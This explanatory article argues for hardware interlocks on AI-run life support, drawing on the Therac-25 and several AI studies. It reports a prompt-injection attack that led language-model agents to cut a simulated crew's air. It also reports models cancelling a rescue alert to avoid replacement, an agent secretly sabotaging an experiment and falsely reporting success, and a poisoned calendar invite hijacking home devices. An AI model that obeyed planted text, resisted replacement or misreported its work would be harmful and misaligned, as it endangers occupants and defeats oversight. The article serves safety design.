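# Physical interlocks for life support and habitats run by AI

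## Life support, automatic control and physical interlocks

A physical interlock is a mechanical, pneumatic or electrical device that blocks or forces an action without running any software. Spacecraft, submarines, intensive care units and chemical plants use interlocks, along with manual controls and separate power supplies, so that no computer has sole command of a function that keeps people alive. Engineers developed these protections for controllers that follow a fixed program. An AI agent instead pursues a task over many steps, reading data and issuing commands through software tools. Anyone who wants an agent to run the air, heat or water where people live has to work out which of these protections still work.

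### What a life support system does

People in a sealed space use up its oxygen and add carbon dioxide, water vapour and heat. A life support system reverses those changes, maintains pressure and supplies clean water. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023), a technical brief drawn from the agency's human spaceflight standard, lists separate requirements for total pressure, the partial pressure of oxygen and an inert gas to dilute it. Partial pressure is the part of the total pressure that one gas contributes, and oxygen's partial pressure governs how much of it reaches the blood. At sea level, oxygen contributes about 21 of 101 kilopascals. If nitrogen replaces the oxygen in a cabin, the occupants can pass out while the total pressure remains normal.

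Designers usually divide life support into subsystems. The plans for Space Station Freedom, the American project that led to the International Space Station, had six, according to *Automation of closed environments in space for human comfort and safety*. One was to control temperature and humidity, and another the cabin pressure and gas mix. A hospital ventilator does a similar job on a much smaller scale, managing pressure and oxygen for one patient.

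NASA's requirements for commercial space stations cap carbon dioxide at 3,950 parts per million, O'Callaghan reports in the magazine *Aerospace America*. That is roughly nine times the outdoor level. A figure for the whole cabin can mislead because the gas can collect in one place. On a 1998 flight, an astronaut who floated into a corner to fetch a bag became lightheaded and nauseated from carbon dioxide that had built up there, and recovered after moving away. Other failures leave less time. Three cosmonauts died in 1971 when their Soyuz 11 capsule lost pressure before re-entry. Life support equipment was itself the hazard on the Russian station Mir in 1997, when a canister meant to give off oxygen caught fire, shot out a three-foot flame for several minutes and filled the station with smoke that took hours to clear.

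### How a control loop runs it

Automatic control works in a loop. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target value (the set point), and an actuator such as a valve, pump, fan or heater changes the thing measured. *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* (Jones, 2019) gives the home thermostat as one of the simplest examples. A thermostat can work without a computer, using metal strips that bend with temperature to close a switch and start the heater when the room gets too cold.

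Where on/off switching is too crude, industry mostly uses the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It takes the error *e*, the gap between measurement and set point, and computes a correction *u*:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

The first term responds to the present error, the second to error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers call choosing the three constants "tuning". A badly tuned loop responds too slowly or swings back and forth around its target. In a carbon dioxide scrubber, *e* might be the excess carbon dioxide and *u* the speed of the fan that pushes cabin air through the absorbing bed.

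A central computer may sit above the separate loops and change their set points, which Jones calls supervisory control. An AI agent in charge of a habitat would probably work at this level. The danger is that a PID loop works the same way whether or not its set point is safe. If the set point for oxygen is 8 kilopascals, too little to stay conscious for long, a well-tuned loop will accurately hold the cabin at that level.

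Loops also depend on feedback, which costs money. *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003) describes a design meeting at NASA's Johnson Space Center in the winter of 1999 at which the engineers settled for cheaper pumps that gave no speed signal. One pressure sensor had to serve eight tubes, so the control software would have to wait three to five minutes for confirmation that a pump had responded to a command. The team accepted the delay after an engineer estimated that the pressure could not build up enough to open the relief valve.

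### Interlocks, overrides and safety systems

Most domestic water heaters have a relief valve too. A spring holds a disc against an opening in the tank. When the pressure exceeds what the spring can hold, commonly around 10 bar in North America, the disc lifts and water escapes. A heat-sensitive element in the same valve also pushes it open at about 99 °C. The thermostat normally keeps the water well below that temperature, so the valve stays closed. The valve is needed when the thermostat sticks with the heater on, and that fault doesn't affect the valve because the two devices share no parts.

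Unlike the relief valve, which forces an action, some interlocks block one. A microwave oven's door latch presses switches in the circuit that powers the magnetron, which generates the microwaves. Opening the door breaks that circuit, whatever the chip behind the keypad is doing. In the usual design, another switch short-circuits the supply and blows a fuse if one of the others has stuck closed.

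A manual override lets a person take over a function from the automation. The red cord on a garage door opener is a good override because pulling it unhooks the door from the motor, so a person can move the door by hand. A "manual" button on a touchscreen sends a request to a computer, so it helps only if that computer is still working.

Industrial plants add safety instrumented systems, which are sensors, logic and valves or switches that are separate from ordinary control and act only to prevent an accident. For example, as a fuel tank fills from a pipeline, the ordinary control system reads a level gauge and stops the pump when the tank is full. If the fuel rises to a second level sensor higher on the tank wall, separate logic closes a separate valve. This second system may go years without acting.

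The logic in such a system may or may not run in software, and the difference matters a good deal when the controller is an AI. A software limit is a rule in or around the code that issues commands, such as one that rejects any oxygen set point below 19 kilopascals. Software limits are cheap and can account for details such as the number of people aboard, but they tend to share a processor and a power supply with the controller they limit, and often the same author wrote both. A programmable safety controller is a separate computer that runs only a short, fixed protective program. Engineers can test it much more thoroughly than a general control system and can restrict who changes it, but somebody can still load a new program. A relief valve, or a float switch wired to a relay, does one thing at one threshold. No message can reprogram it, but it will act at that threshold even when there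 is a good reason to go past it.

Strictly speaking, only this last sort of device, which has no software, is a physical interlock. NASA's water system had one, a relief valve, along with a software limit that shut off a tube's pumps and issued a warning if the pressure in the tube ran too high.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine, is the standard example of what can happen when a manufacturer removes hardware safety checks and relies on software ones. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

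Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had earlier built two machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with the French company CGR. Both were older designs with a minicomputer added for convenience. The hardware could run without the computer and kept its usual interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the beam. AECL chose not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied on software for much of their function. A single programmer had written that software in assembly language, reusing some routines from the earlier models.

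The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, using a turntable to put the right equipment in the beam's path. For electrons, magnets on the turntable spread a weak beam over the treatment area. For X-rays, the beam current was about a hundred times greater, and the beam passed through a target and a cone-shaped filter. A third position held only a mirror, for aiming with ordinary light. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received an enormous dose. Three microswitches detected the turntable's position, but they were sensors rather than interlocks because they only reported to the computer, whose program determined whether the beam could fire.

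AECL installed eleven machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. A normal single treatment is about 200 rads, and a dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills half of those exposed.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 rads | Lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder |
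| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 rads | Died of cancer that November; the radiation had destroyed a hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Survived after surgery, with minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 rads | Paralysis; died of complications five months later |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Over 4,000 rads by the hospital's measurement, 25,000 by AECL's | Died three weeks later |
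| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 rads | Already terminally ill; died in April of complications related to the overdose |

At Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, then moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its bending magnets, and because of a flaw in the program, most edits made during that time never reached the routine that set the beam. Another routine did pick up the correction and moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The program did not check that the beam setting and turntable position matched. In the March accident, the screen showed "beam ready", then "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescription. The dose reading was low because the chambers that measured the radiation had saturated. Having seen many harmless stoppages, the operator pressed the key to proceed,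 and the beam fired again.

The second Yakima accident had a different cause. During set-up, the program added one to a counter on every pass and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" on one of those passes, with the mirror still under the beam. Nobody established which faults caused the first three overdoses.

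The best evidence of what the missing hardware would have done comes from the older machine, the Therac-20. Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiotherapy centre, had noticed that the centre's Therac-20 tripped fuses and breakers whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, he traced the trips to unusual editing at the console and found the same software error. Leveson and Turner write that the error was a nuisance on the Therac-20 because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. Accident history rarely offers a closer approximation to a controlled comparison. However, the fuses had been tripping ever since the centre acquired the machine, concealing a lethal error in code that AECL went on to reuse. When people reset an interlock without investigating why it tripped, bad software can appear reliable.

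AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and, without justification, put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL blamed a microswitch, though it could not reproduce the fault, and told hospitals that its modification improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude. In September 1985 an independent consultant recommended adding a sensor, separate from the computer, to verify the turntable's position, and the Canadian regulator asked for the same thing in November. AECL did not install one, and the turntable was in the wrong position at Yakima sixteen months after the consultant's advice.

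In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective and required a hardware interlock on the turntable. The FDA reasoned, in an internal memorandum quoted by Leveson and Turner, that it could not find every failure mode of the software, so correcting the known ones would not make the whole machine safe. AECL's final plan that July also added a circuit, independent of the software, to stop the beam after a single excessive pulse.

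Leveson and Turner conclude that designers should keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and should treat software as a component that can fail and never rely on it alone for safety. One reason they give is that hardware fails in fewer ways, so its failures are easier to protect against. They are equally firm that bugs were only part of the case. AECL had no procedure for following up reports of injury and placed far too much trust in its own risk figures. Leveson and Turner describe safety as a property of the system in which the software runs, not of the software itself.

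Thirty years after the Therac-25 accidents, Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found that designers still often replaced hardware backups with software, and that software often controlled the backups that remained. She also notes that the Therac-25 was unusual, because nearly all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, meaning that the program did what its specification called for but the specification was wrong. Hardware can have the same problem, for example when a relief valve is set to the wrong pressure.

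### Automatic control of habitats

Space engineers have wanted automated life support since the 1960s, but little of it has reached orbit. Jones traces the plans to a 1966 General Dynamics study, which called for automatic control of pressure, temperature, oxygen, carbon dioxide and humidity, with manual override. NASA at first expected its space station to have supervisory control over the whole life support system, but found this infeasible in the early 1990s. As of 2019, the International Space Station still used conventional controllers on each processor. Jones notes that simple control was enough in an early chamber test partly because the volume of air in the chamber buffered oxygen and carbon dioxide levels, so they did not need close regulation.

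Ground tests went further. In 1995 a man spent fifteen days in an airlock at Johnson Space Center, breathing oxygen from wheat in a connected chamber, while AI software monitored the crop's climate and raised warnings. In 1997 two men and two women lived in a closed chamber for 91 days. Machinery recycled the air for three of them and a wheat crop did so for the fourth. Bonasso and colleagues report that the AI software in this test moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between the crew's quarters, the plant chamber, an airlock and storage tanks, and scheduled planting, harvesting and the burning of waste.

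The software used an architecture called 3T, for its three tiers. The bottom tier holds "skills", small routines that read sensors and operate valves and pumps in near-real time. The middle tier, the sequencer, combines skills into procedures from a human-written library and chooses among them as conditions change. The top tier is a planner that handles goals, resources and timing over longer periods. If a skill cannot maintain its required state, it notifies the sequencer, which tries an alternative procedure and, as a last resort, puts the equipment into a safe condition. The planner can then draw up a new plan.

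*Intelligent Control of Life Support Systems for Space Habitats* (Schreckenghost, Ryan and colleagues, 1998) reports that the software handled normal operation and the anomalies its designers expected, while the crew stepped in only for exceptional or novel situations. It ran around the clock for 73 consecutive days of the test. Before that, people had done much of the work by hand through ordinary process control software, and *Intelligent Control of Product Gas Transfer for Air Revitalization* (Schreckenghost, Edeen and colleagues, 1998) found that 3T significantly reduced the test engineers' workload. These are the developers' own accounts, and engineers outside the chamber were on hand day and night. The test is good evidence that such software can take over routine gas management when people's lives depend on it, but weaker evidence about what would happen without engineers outside.

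CASE, a "cognitive architecture for space exploration" from the Texas company TRACLabs, extended the same design in 2018. In *CASE*, Bonasso, Hart and colleagues describe an automated planner on top, a library of procedures beneath it, a database of facts about the base and a dialogue program through which the crew could ask questions and give orders. The simulated base had a crew of six, solar panels, rovers and a life support model called BioSim, which researchers have since used to test AI agents. CASE managed the base for about four hours, according to Choi's *This HAL 9000-Inspired AI Simulation Kept Its Virtual Astronauts Alive* (2018), and was designed to carry out a plan only after sharing it with people and getting their consent.

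CASE recovered poorly from crashes. It could restart its failed programs, but most of them kept no record of what they had been doing, so the demonstration had to start over. Bonasso and colleagues admit that on a real base, the restarted software would try to switch on life support equipment that was already running, causing the procedures, and therefore the plan, to fail.

### What changes when the controller is an AI agent

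Bonasso told Choi that his colleagues did not worry about losing control of CASE, because "it can't do anything it's not programmed to do." That was a fair answer for CASE, since people had written its procedures and a patient engineer could have read them all and listed every command that might reach a valve.

The answer does not apply to an agent built on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text that produces its next step as more text. Such an agent makes up its procedures as it goes. It may issue familiar commands in an order that nobody has tried, write a new script, or treat an alarm as a faulty sensor and carry on. Designers should limit this by giving it only a few tools, but a short list of permitted commands still leaves their order and timing open. At Tyler, every keystroke was legitimate, and the failure occurred because of how fast they were typed.

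A language model also accepts a wider range of inputs than CASE's dialogue program, which matched each sentence against stored patterns, such as a request for the location of a rover. The model can act on anything it reads, including maintenance logs, manuals, crew messages and the output of other programs. An old note that a carbon dioxide sensor reads high and can be ignored may affect what the agent does months after someone has replaced the sensor. A sentence planted by an outsider may also affect what it does.

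Testing also gives less assurance with an AI agent. AECL could repair the Therac-25's two software errors once people had found them. An agent's response to the same reading can vary from run to run or with a small change of wording, and its supplier may replace the underlying model. This difficulty affects safety engineering well beyond life support, and the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses it. An agent also poses a hazard that the Therac-25 did not. The Therac-25's bugs got past the software checks by accident, but an agent with broad access to a computer system may find that a software limit blocks its assigned task, and may be able to edit the limit.

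The agent could still be useful. The 91-day software left novel situations to the crew, and those are where a system that can read a manual and reason about an unfamiliar fault would help most. The case for physical interlocks is that they let people have some of that help without having to predict everything the agent might do. For example, a relief valve opens at the same pressure whether a PID loop, a technician or a language model sent the command that overfilled the tank.

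The relief valve protects against too much pressure, but people in a sealed cabin can also die when a process stops, such as when an agent switches off the oxygen generator. Preventing that requires hardware that keeps the process running against the controller's commands, which is considerably harder to build than a device that shuts something off.

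## How AI agents have behaved in charge of life support

Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put eleven language models, one at a time, in charge of a simulated lunar habitat and tried to persuade them to cut off the crew's air. Although the crew was also simulated, the study is the most direct evidence so far of what a physical interlock would have to withstand.

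### The simulated habitat

The habitat was a modified version of BioSim, the life support model that CASE also used. It had five compartments of 18,000 litres each and four crew members who could not leave or rescue themselves. Two units removed carbon dioxide and a third generated oxygen. The agent could read the atmosphere in each compartment, check where the crew were and whether they were alive, inspect equipment, and set flows and power levels. Habdank counted setting the power of any of these three units to zero as a shutdown. The habitat was stable when left alone, so the air could go seriously wrong only if the agent gave a command.

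Each run, or episode, began with 24 simulated hours of normal operation before the agent took over. The agent then worked up to 24 shifts, called watches, four hours apart. Its system prompt (the instructions an operator gives a model before it starts) was about 2,500 words long. The prompt gave the agent the standing duty of keeping the four people alive and required it to read a communications feed on every watch.

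That feed was the attacker's only way in. It carried truthful data for the first six watches. From the seventh, the truthful data came with an instalment of a misleading message. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that an agent reads as part of its work. Over successive watches, the message gave the agent a false account of its situation, in which keeping the crew alive was not its job. It contained no argument that the crew should die, and in the main versions it mentioned no equipment until the tenth of twelve instalments. The attacker could not operate any equipment or falsify a sensor, so an agent that complied could still see the carbon dioxide rising, and it could switch the units back on at any time.

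Habdank also varied how the system prompt described the feed. Under the "trusted" framing, the agent was to treat the text as its own assignment. The "peer" framing described the text as coming from a peer with no authority to give orders. The "untrusted" framing described it as unverified in origin and explicitly not an order. The "unlabelled" framing left the agent to judge the text's status for itself.

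Two other attacks served as comparisons. One asked the agent only to skip its second reading of the feed on each watch, a redundant check whose omission would harm no one. The other, which Habdank calls the adapted attack, began with the same nine instalments as the lethal attack but ended with that same harmless request and an instruction to keep life support running.

Habdank ran 893 episodes with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. An automated reviewer discarded episodes with technical faults, such as incomplete runs, and kept 720 from ten of the models.

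### What the agents did

In 38 full-length episodes without an attack, no agent shut down life support. One crew member died in one of them, but BioSim gives each person a small random chance of dying even in good air. Zero shutdowns in 38 episodes is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 9% per episode, by the statistical method Habdank uses elsewhere in the study. Nothing in the habitat broke down, so these runs provide little evidence of how an agent would cope with a leak or a failed pump.

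Under the lethal attack, agents shut down life support in 90 episodes, and the whole crew died in 30 of them. Under the adapted attack, the whole crew died in another five episodes, although the attack text contained no request to change life support. In a further 12 episodes, one to three people died after a shutdown.

The table gives the number of lethal-attack episodes in which an agent issued a shutdown, for xAI's Grok models and OpenAI's GPT models. The longer prompt added about 80 words describing the redundant check.

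| Model | Trusted | Peer | Unlabelled | Untrusted | Episodes with whole crew dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 (both prompts) | 15 of 15 | 11 of 41 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 15 | 19 |
| Grok 4.7 (longer prompt) | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (shorter prompt) | 16 of 16 | 10 of 20 | not run | 4 of 17 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6, three variants (longer prompt) | 16 of 17 | 2 of 24 | 0 of 12 | not run | 0 |
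| GPT-6, three variants (longer prompt) | 1 of 33 | not run | 0 of 24 | not run | 0 |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 issued no shutdown in 13 lethal-attack episodes across the trusted, peer and untrusted framings. The smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5 issued a shutdown in five of ten, though a configuration error makes its results hard to compare across framings. In the worst Haiku case, both carbon dioxide units stayed off for seven watches, or about 28 hours, before the agent noticed that the crew could no longer work and switched one back on.

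Grok 4.7's behavior depended heavily on how the prompt described the feed. It cut life support in all six episodes when the text arrived as its own assignment, and in none of six when identical text came from a peer. In one refusal, it cited the sender's lack of authority and the four living people as reasons. The first reason does not apply when the prompt presents the text as the model's own assignment.

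Of the 90 agents that cut life support, 45 turned it back on at some point, but 26 of them later switched it off again. GPT-5.6 agents reversed a shutdown in 39 of 48 episodes, while Grok agents did so in 1 of 36. GPT-5.6 agents were more likely to restore the equipment when carbon dioxide was high. They did so in 20% of the watches that followed a reading in the upper two thirds of the range, against 7% after a reading in the lowest third. One Grok 4.7 agent, after reading that a crew member had died, described the death in its reasoning as "the expected outcome" of leaving the equipment off.

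Under the adapted attack, Grok agents restored life support 17 times, all on the one watch when the attacker's text told them to keep it running. Whether those crews had air depended on the latest text in the feed, and the cabin readings made no visible difference.

### Why filtering the messages would not have been enough

Screening incoming text for dangerous requests would have caught little here, because in 70 of the 90 episodes the agent shut down life support before the message had named any equipment. The agent had worked out for itself what the false story implied. One Grok 4.6 agent switched off both carbon dioxide units and the oxygen distribution on watch 8, then the oxygen generator, water processing and ventilation on watch 9. It received the equipment names on watch 16, and the whole crew was dead by watch 20, two days after the first command.

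Habdank concludes that a system should check an agent's actions against standing duties as the agent takes them, as well as screening what it reads. This also supports putting protection at the equipment, because each of these shutdowns reached the habitat as an ordinary command to set a unit's power to zero, which hardware can ignore.

The protection would have to cover more than the three units the attacker had in mind. In one episode that Habdank did not count as a shutdown, a Grok 4.6 agent turned off the ventilation between compartments, and carbon dioxide rose to 6.6% of the air, four times the highest level in any episode without an attack. In another, a GPT-5.6 agent turned off the oxygen pressure control, and the oxygen level fell. Nobody died in either episode, but protecting only the scrubbers and the oxygen generator would not have prevented these failures.

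Habdank found no sign that any model resisted lethal requests more than trivial ones, so the results give no reason to expect a request's severity to provide protection. Under the trusted framing, at least one watch ended without life support in 13 of the 17 episodes in which GPT-5.6 faced the lethal attack. When the attack asked it only to skip the redundant check, it did so in 5 of 17. That difference is suggestive at best, because Habdank made roughly 100 such comparisons and this one is not statistically significant after correcting for that number. The two messages also differed in how easily an agent could check them. An agent could check a claim that the redundant check had lapsed against its own instructions, but it could not directly verify that its duty to the crew had passed to someone else.

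The agent could have looked for evidence that another station had taken over the crew's air. That station's actions would have shown up in the plant's readings, and they did not. Habdank suggests that a robust agent would treat any account of its own situation as a claim to test against its instruments, and some agents did reverse course after reading the instruments. Others refused from the start. A GPT-6 agent recognized where the message was leading after a single instalment that named no equipment, and wrote, "I will not shut down life support for the four living crew."

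### How far to trust these results

The samples are small, with six to twenty episodes in most conditions. Zero shutdowns in six episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%. For Claude Sonnet 5's clean record in 13 episodes, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 23%, which is too high for a component that can kill four people.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Habdank developed the messages mainly against Grok, then gave each model family the version that had worked on it in screening, sometimes after only one or two successes. When Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna were given the same three versions early in the study, the GPT model was at least as likely to issue a shutdown under every framing. The two sets of GPT-5.6 episodes are also hard to compare. Luna kept life support off to the end in 15 of 16 trusted episodes with the shorter prompt, while the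 GPT-5.6 variants did so in only 1 of 17 with the longer prompt and a different message. The prompt, the message and the mix of variants all differed, so any of them could explain the gap.

GPT-6 did improve, but Habdank attacked the newer models only with messages that had worked on their predecessors. An attacker who spent as long on GPT-6 as Habdank spent on the older models might do better. Habdank also never sent GPT-6 the messages under which GPT-5.6 Luna had kept its shutdowns in place to the end.

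The trusted framing also favors the attacker. The system prompt told the agent to keep the crew alive and to treat the feed as its assignment, without saying which took priority, so an agent that cut the air was, in a sense, following one of its operator's instructions. Habdank also does not estimate how hard it would be for an outsider to reach such a channel. This makes the result less damning for the models, but it does not help the designer much, because a real habitat would probably need a channel for orders from outside, and somebody might one day send a bad message through it.

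BioSim simplifies both equipment and physiology. Random deaths occurred in 19 of 590 full-length episodes without a shutdown, so Habdank scored the agents on their commands rather than on deaths alone. The study is therefore much better evidence of which commands an agent might give than of how quickly real people would die.

Some models may have recognised that they were being tested. Early on, agents noticed clues such as placeholder crew names and a clock that stood still between readings. After Habdank removed these, the agents stopped calling the habitat a simulation in their reports, but Grok 4.7 referred to one in its recorded reasoning before the attack began in 54 of 72 episodes. Under the peer framing, it made such references in five of six episodes and cut nothing, which fits poorly with the possible explanation that it cut the air elsewhere because it believed nobody would die.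 Nobody can tell whether GPT-5.6 suspected a simulation, because OpenAI's service returned no record of its reasoning.

### A person trapped in a server room

The agents in the lunar habitat had no goal that killing the crew would serve. In 2025, Anthropic had already tested what models do when a death would serve their goal. In the test, the model handled email at a fictional company and was instructed to promote American interests. It learned that an executive with a different agenda was about to replace it with a model that had other goals. The executive then became trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and an automatic alert went to emergency services. The model could cancel alerts but was supposed to do so only for false alarms, and its prompt warned that cancelling one could endanger people.

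Each model was run 100 times. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the alert in 94% of runs, Claude Sonnet 3.6 in 93%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 90%, Grok 3 Beta in 85%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 83%, Claude Opus 4 in 65%, GPT-4.1 in 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 22% and GPT-4.5 Preview in 7%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never cancelled it. Anthropic had first run a version with no conflict between the model and the executive, and excluded any model that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of those runs, so simple misunderstanding of the alert cannot explain the high rates.

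The scenario was, as Anthropic said, "extremely contrived". The company had built its scenarios to close off harmless ways for a model to protect its goal, and at the time it knew of no such behaviour in real use. A companion scenario about blackmail may be more useful to designers of life support. When Anthropic added plain instructions not to jeopardise human safety or use people's private affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4's rate of blackmail fell from 96% to 37%. The instructions helped, but they fell far short of what an interlock has to achieve.

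### What newer models do

Several newer models do far better in these scenarios. In 2026 reruns of the server-room test, recent Claude and GPT models cancelled the alert in none or almost none of the runs, although some models from other developers still cancelled it in more than 80%.

Part of the improvement comes from better training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas. Its rate of misbehaviour fell almost to zero in three fictional scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Training on situations that closely resembled the scenarios also lowered the rate, but the improvement carried over less well to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often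 than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A habitat operator who sees an excellent score on a life support test should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on similar tests.

The murder rate may also have fallen partly because models recognise the scenarios as tests. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* reports that this "largely invalidated" three of the company's hand-built tests. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic says the tests covered blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The company declined to publish full results because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real emergencies. Nobody yet knows how much of the fall would persist in a habitat that the model believed was real.

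Researchers keep finding new failures as they test new scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed each model in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that the job had finished without errors. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Most of the other models also interfered in some runs, but nearly always told the team. The researchers had searched for a scenario that would produce this behaviour, so the rates cannot be used to rank the models. The results do suggest that an agent's status report is poor evidence that a fan is running. Habdank likewise found agents reporting readings they had never taken.

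Using a second AI to monitor the first does not fully solve the problem. Lynch and colleagues showed models cases in which another model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether it had followed those instructions. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time when an honest label would have helped to train such refusals out of future models, and 17% of the time when the researchers reversed the consequence. Stricter labelling rules reduced the 86% to 7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a label. The cases involved values that Claude models tend to defend, and models from other companies made the error less often.

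### Hijacking a home

All the evidence so far on AI agents in charge of life support comes from simulations and written scenarios. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes an attack on real equipment, but in an apartment in Tel Aviv. Three security researchers hid instructions in a Google Calendar invitation, which Gemini, Google's AI assistant, read when they later asked it for a summary. The lights went out, the shutters on four windows rolled up and the boiler came on.

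This was a demonstration by researchers, not a crime, and Google said it had fixed the specific flaws (Android Authority, 2025). It showed that planted text can travel through a commercial assistant to a physical device, a question that Habdank's simulation leaves open. The attack was also much simpler than the one on the lunar habitat, which involved arguing the AI out of a duty over several days. Here the researchers planted an instruction to do something the assistant did routinely, at a time when nobody had asked for it.

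If a boiler comes on unexpectedly, it normally still has its own thermostat and relief valve, so the likely result is a larger heating bill. The same attack would be more serious if the assistant could turn the heating off in winter, because few houses have a device to keep it on.

### The failures to design for

Habitat designers need to plan for three kinds of failure: error, manipulation, and an agent that pursues a goal against the occupants' interests.

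An agent makes an error when it tries to do its job but gets it wrong, for example by trusting a broken sensor or going further than anyone intended. Errors of this general kind have already happened in the real world. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, three of which it found by searching about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests. In October 2026 the company also reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. None of these incidents involved an air supply. The 38 quiet episodes in the lunar habitat are mildly encouraging about error, but the agents had no emergency to handle.

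Manipulation means feeding the agent text that changes what it does. The Tel Aviv demonstration worked on a commercial product and real household devices. Shutdowns of life support and the resulting deaths have occurred only in simulation.

People argue most about the third failure, because the lethal examples come from scenarios as artificial as the server room. A milder version, far less serious than cutting off someone's oxygen, has happened in deployment. Lynch and colleagues cite an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force them to change their mind.

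A mistaken agent, a manipulated agent and an agent with its own goal can all send the same command, such as one to switch off a fan, but they may differ in how long they keep trying. A mistaken agent may well leave the fan alone once someone has switched it back on. A manipulated one may switch it off again, as agents did in 26 of Habdank's episodes, and one with its own goal may falsely report that the fan is running. The hardware therefore has to keep blocking such commands for as long as the agent sends them, and the occupants need a way to check their air that does not depend on the agent.

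## Deciding what counts as safe for each function, and how long people have

Hardware can block a dangerous command only if somebody has first worked out which commands are dangerous, and that depends on circumstances. Closing an oxygen valve can suffocate a crew, but during a fire it may save them. Before choosing relays or valves, a designer needs to list the functions that keep people alive, define a safe state for each, and estimate how long the occupants would survive if that function failed.

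### Must-work and must-not-work functions

Spacecraft engineers call a function "must-work" if people can die when it stops, and "must-not-work" if people can die when it operates at the wrong time. NASA's *Software Safety Analysis*, a chapter of its software engineering handbook, says it is not uncommon for a function to be both, and gives the example of opening a folded solar array, which has to happen in orbit but must not happen during launch. Supplying oxygen to a cabin is also both, because too little suffocates people and too much makes everything burn more easily.

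The two classes need opposite kinds of protection. An oxygen line is more likely to keep flowing with two valves side by side, because oxygen can pass through either one. A vent is less likely to release air by accident with two valves in a row, because both have to open. If a designer swaps the arrangements, each system becomes more dangerous than it would be with a single valve.

*Commercial Human-Rated System Certification* (2018), a standard from the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety (IAASS), requires any function whose loss could kill someone to keep working after any two failures or operator errors. It also requires at least three independent inhibits on any function that could kill someone by operating when it shouldn't. An inhibit is a barrier that, while in place, prevents the function from operating.

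NASA's rules for computers also distinguish must-work functions from must-not-work functions. *Computer-Based Control System Safety Requirements* (SSP 50038, 1995) sets minimum requirements for computers on the International Space Station, and NASA's *ISS Safety Requirements Document* (2019) explains which parts apply to which equipment. Computers that control a hazard must meet the general requirements, and all others are exempt. If software provides more than one of the controls on a single hazard, the designer must also meet the requirements for must-work functions, must-not-work functions or both, unless the computers themselves can tolerate failures.

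For a must-not-work function, the designer can contain faults, separate the control paths or make the computer fail safe. NASA does not offer the fail-safe option for must-work functions. According to the same document, a fail-safe computer typically leaves the equipment inoperable after the first failure. That is acceptable for a vent valve but not for a fan that someone needs.

### Drawing up the list

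A list that starts from what people need, such as breathable air where each person is sleeping, would include the ventilation that one of Habdank's agents turned off. Starting from an equipment list tends to miss things like this.

In its standard for crewed spacecraft, NASA (2023) counts a subsystem as critical if its loss or improper performance could cause a death, a permanent disability or an aborted mission. Improper performance matters with an AI agent because the agent can harm people without switching anything off, for example by running a heater too hard.

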